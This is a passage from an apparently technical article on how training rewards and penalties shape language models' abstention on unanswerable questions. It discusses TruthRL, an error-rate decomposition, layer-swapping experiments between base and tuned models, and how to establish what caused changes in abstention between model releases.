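|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Penalty for wrongly declining cut to 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| No penalty for wrongly declining | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
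| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The penalty's effect is roughly what the incentives predict. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, p the chance of answering correctly if it is not, and k the penalty. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average. Declining with a correct explanation earns u − (1 − u)k, so it pays when

u / (1 − u) > p + k

With p at 0.6, a model should decline once u exceeds 38% with no penalty, 52% with a penalty of 0.5 and 62% with a penalty of 1. Introducing the penalty did sharply reduce both kinds of declining. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 raised the share of unanswerable questions declined by 4 points, contrary to the prediction, but each row seems to come from a single run, and a difference this small might reverse with another seed.

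The last row is closest to the running example. Training without unanswerable questions never rewarded "I don't know" and often punished it, and the model almost stopped giving that response. On answerable questions, the share of responses that were neither right nor abstentions stayed at 32%, while right answers rose by about as much as abstentions fell. If all of those remaining responses count as wrong answers, the *Nature* study's measure, i/(a + i), would rise from 63% to 98% with no increase in errors. But on unanswerable questions, where any answer is an error, the share of responses without an abstention rose from 91% to 96%.

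Changing the size of a reward can also have almost no effect. TruthRL, a 2026 method, gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with this method using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Like a penalty stated in a prompt, each reward implies a confidence threshold for answering. For an abstention reward of s, the threshold is (1 + s)/2, which gives 25%, 50% and 75%. A model that followed these thresholds should answer far fewer questions under the highest reward. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points across the three rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the shares were 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. In the ninth combination, the share moved by 7 points in the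 wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the problem to the training algorithm, which provides less signal as a model comes to abstain consistently. Both methods use algorithms that score each response relative to others sampled for the same question. If all the samples are abstentions, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question, whatever the reward is. An outsider who learned the exact reward used to train a commercial model therefore could not calculate its abstention rate from that alone.

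### Better answers or better abstention

A model trained to abstain can make fewer errors for two reasons, because it declines the right questions or because the training improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues separate these. If the model answers a share c of N questions, its error rate on them is

[W − (F − B) − D] / (cN)

where W is the number of questions it got wrong before training, F the number of wrong answers that training fixed, B the number of right answers it broke, and D the number of previously wrong questions that it now declines. Suppose that a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong. After abstention training it declines 400, of which 300 were wrong before, and training has fixed 50 more answers than it broke. It makes 150 errors in 600 answers, or 25%. Had the original model declined an equally well-chosen 400 questions, its error rate would be 200 in 600, or 33%. The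 8-point improvement comes entirely from better answers.

TruthRL's results follow this pattern. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones its starting model had got wrong. The researchers then left the starting model unchanged and withheld its least confident answers until it answered as many questions as TruthRL. When they measured confidence by how much several sampled answers differed in meaning, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. A cruder measure based on token probabilities gave only 59.5%, so using that measure alone would have made TruthRL seem better at abstaining than the starting model could be. TruthRL's error rate was still lower, at 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers were more accurate.

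They also trained the same models purely for accuracy, scoring both abstentions and errors at −1, and afterwards withheld answers using a classifier fitted to the models' internal activations. When both methods answered the same number of questions, this one's error rate averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's, though it was lower only on Qwen3-8B and slightly higher on the other two models. Training that never rewarded abstention thus gave about as good a basis for declining questions as training that did. A fall in errors after a developer adds abstention training is therefore weak evidence that the training taught the model when to abstain.

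### Exchanging layers between base and tuned models

Changing the training shows what can produce a behaviour but not which parts of the network produce it. Because a tuned model has the same architecture as its base, researchers can run a prompt through the early layers of one and the late layers of the other. Zhou did this at the first token where the two models disagree. The outcome M is the score (logit) of the tuned model's preferred token minus that of the base model's. The interaction between early and late layers is

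[M(tuned, tuned) − M(tuned, base)] − [M(base, tuned) − M(base, base)]

where each pair gives the source of the early layers, then of the late ones. This is a difference-in-differences in which the researcher can run all four cells.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers raised M by an average of 0.76 when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.44 when they followed their own, so their effect depended heavily on changes that tuning had made earlier in the network. But on mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for mathematics, worked about as well without the earlier changes, raising M by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after their own.

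To test whether training alone could alter this dependence, Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models on identical responses in four formats. One model in each pair learned to produce a format when asked in ordinary words, and the other learned to do so when given an invented code. The code raised the interaction by 5.6 in Qwen3-4B and by 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, with an increase for all three seeds in both models. Models can thus learn the same responses while dividing the work differently between layers. Researchers cannot tell from this division alone which data or reward a developer used.

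For abstention, M could compare the first token of "I don't know" with the first token of an answer. If the tuned late layers suppressed abstention even when they followed the base model's early layers, a researcher would know where to look for the change. The result would still cover only one token, in a combination of layers that no developer trained together. The exchange also requires matching layers, so researchers cannot use it to compare a small model with a large one.

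### From "can cause" to "did cause"

Liang and colleagues showed that a reward can nearly eliminate "I don't know" in a 3B model. Tuning can therefore cause such a change, but their result doesn't establish that it caused the fall from 300 abstentions to 50 in the running example. The developer may have used a different reward, or a larger model may simply have known more answers. An experiment on public weights estimates the effect of the researcher's own training, for the particular starting model and amount of training used.

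A proposed cause is more convincing if it also reproduces the release's other changes. For example, training without unanswerable questions lowered abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so it would poorly explain a successor that declines fewer answerable questions but more unanswerable ones. The researcher also needs to rule out that any further training, even on unrelated text, would have had the same effect. For this reason, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) ask for placebo controls in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*.

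Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave stronger evidence than most that task training actually caused newer models to outperform older ones. Several developers had said they used instruction data in pretraining. Fine-tuning older models on task data reproduced the newer models' lead, and giving both generations the same task training removed it. A classifier that saw only compute and accuracy could tell newer models from fine-tuned older ones just 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Task training is therefore a likely cause of the average gap between the two generations. The evidence is weaker for any single model, since developers' practices differed and the classifier used only two facts about each model.

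The most direct test is to repeat the developer's training process with one component removed. With Tülu 3's public data and code, a researcher could rerun all the tuning stages from the Llama 3.1 base model several times with the full data and several times without CoCoNot, the examples of questions to decline. If the full runs matched the released model's abstention rate and the runs without CoCoNot fell clearly below it, the researcher could conclude that CoCoNot raised abstention in that release. Outsiders cannot run the same test on Qwen3.
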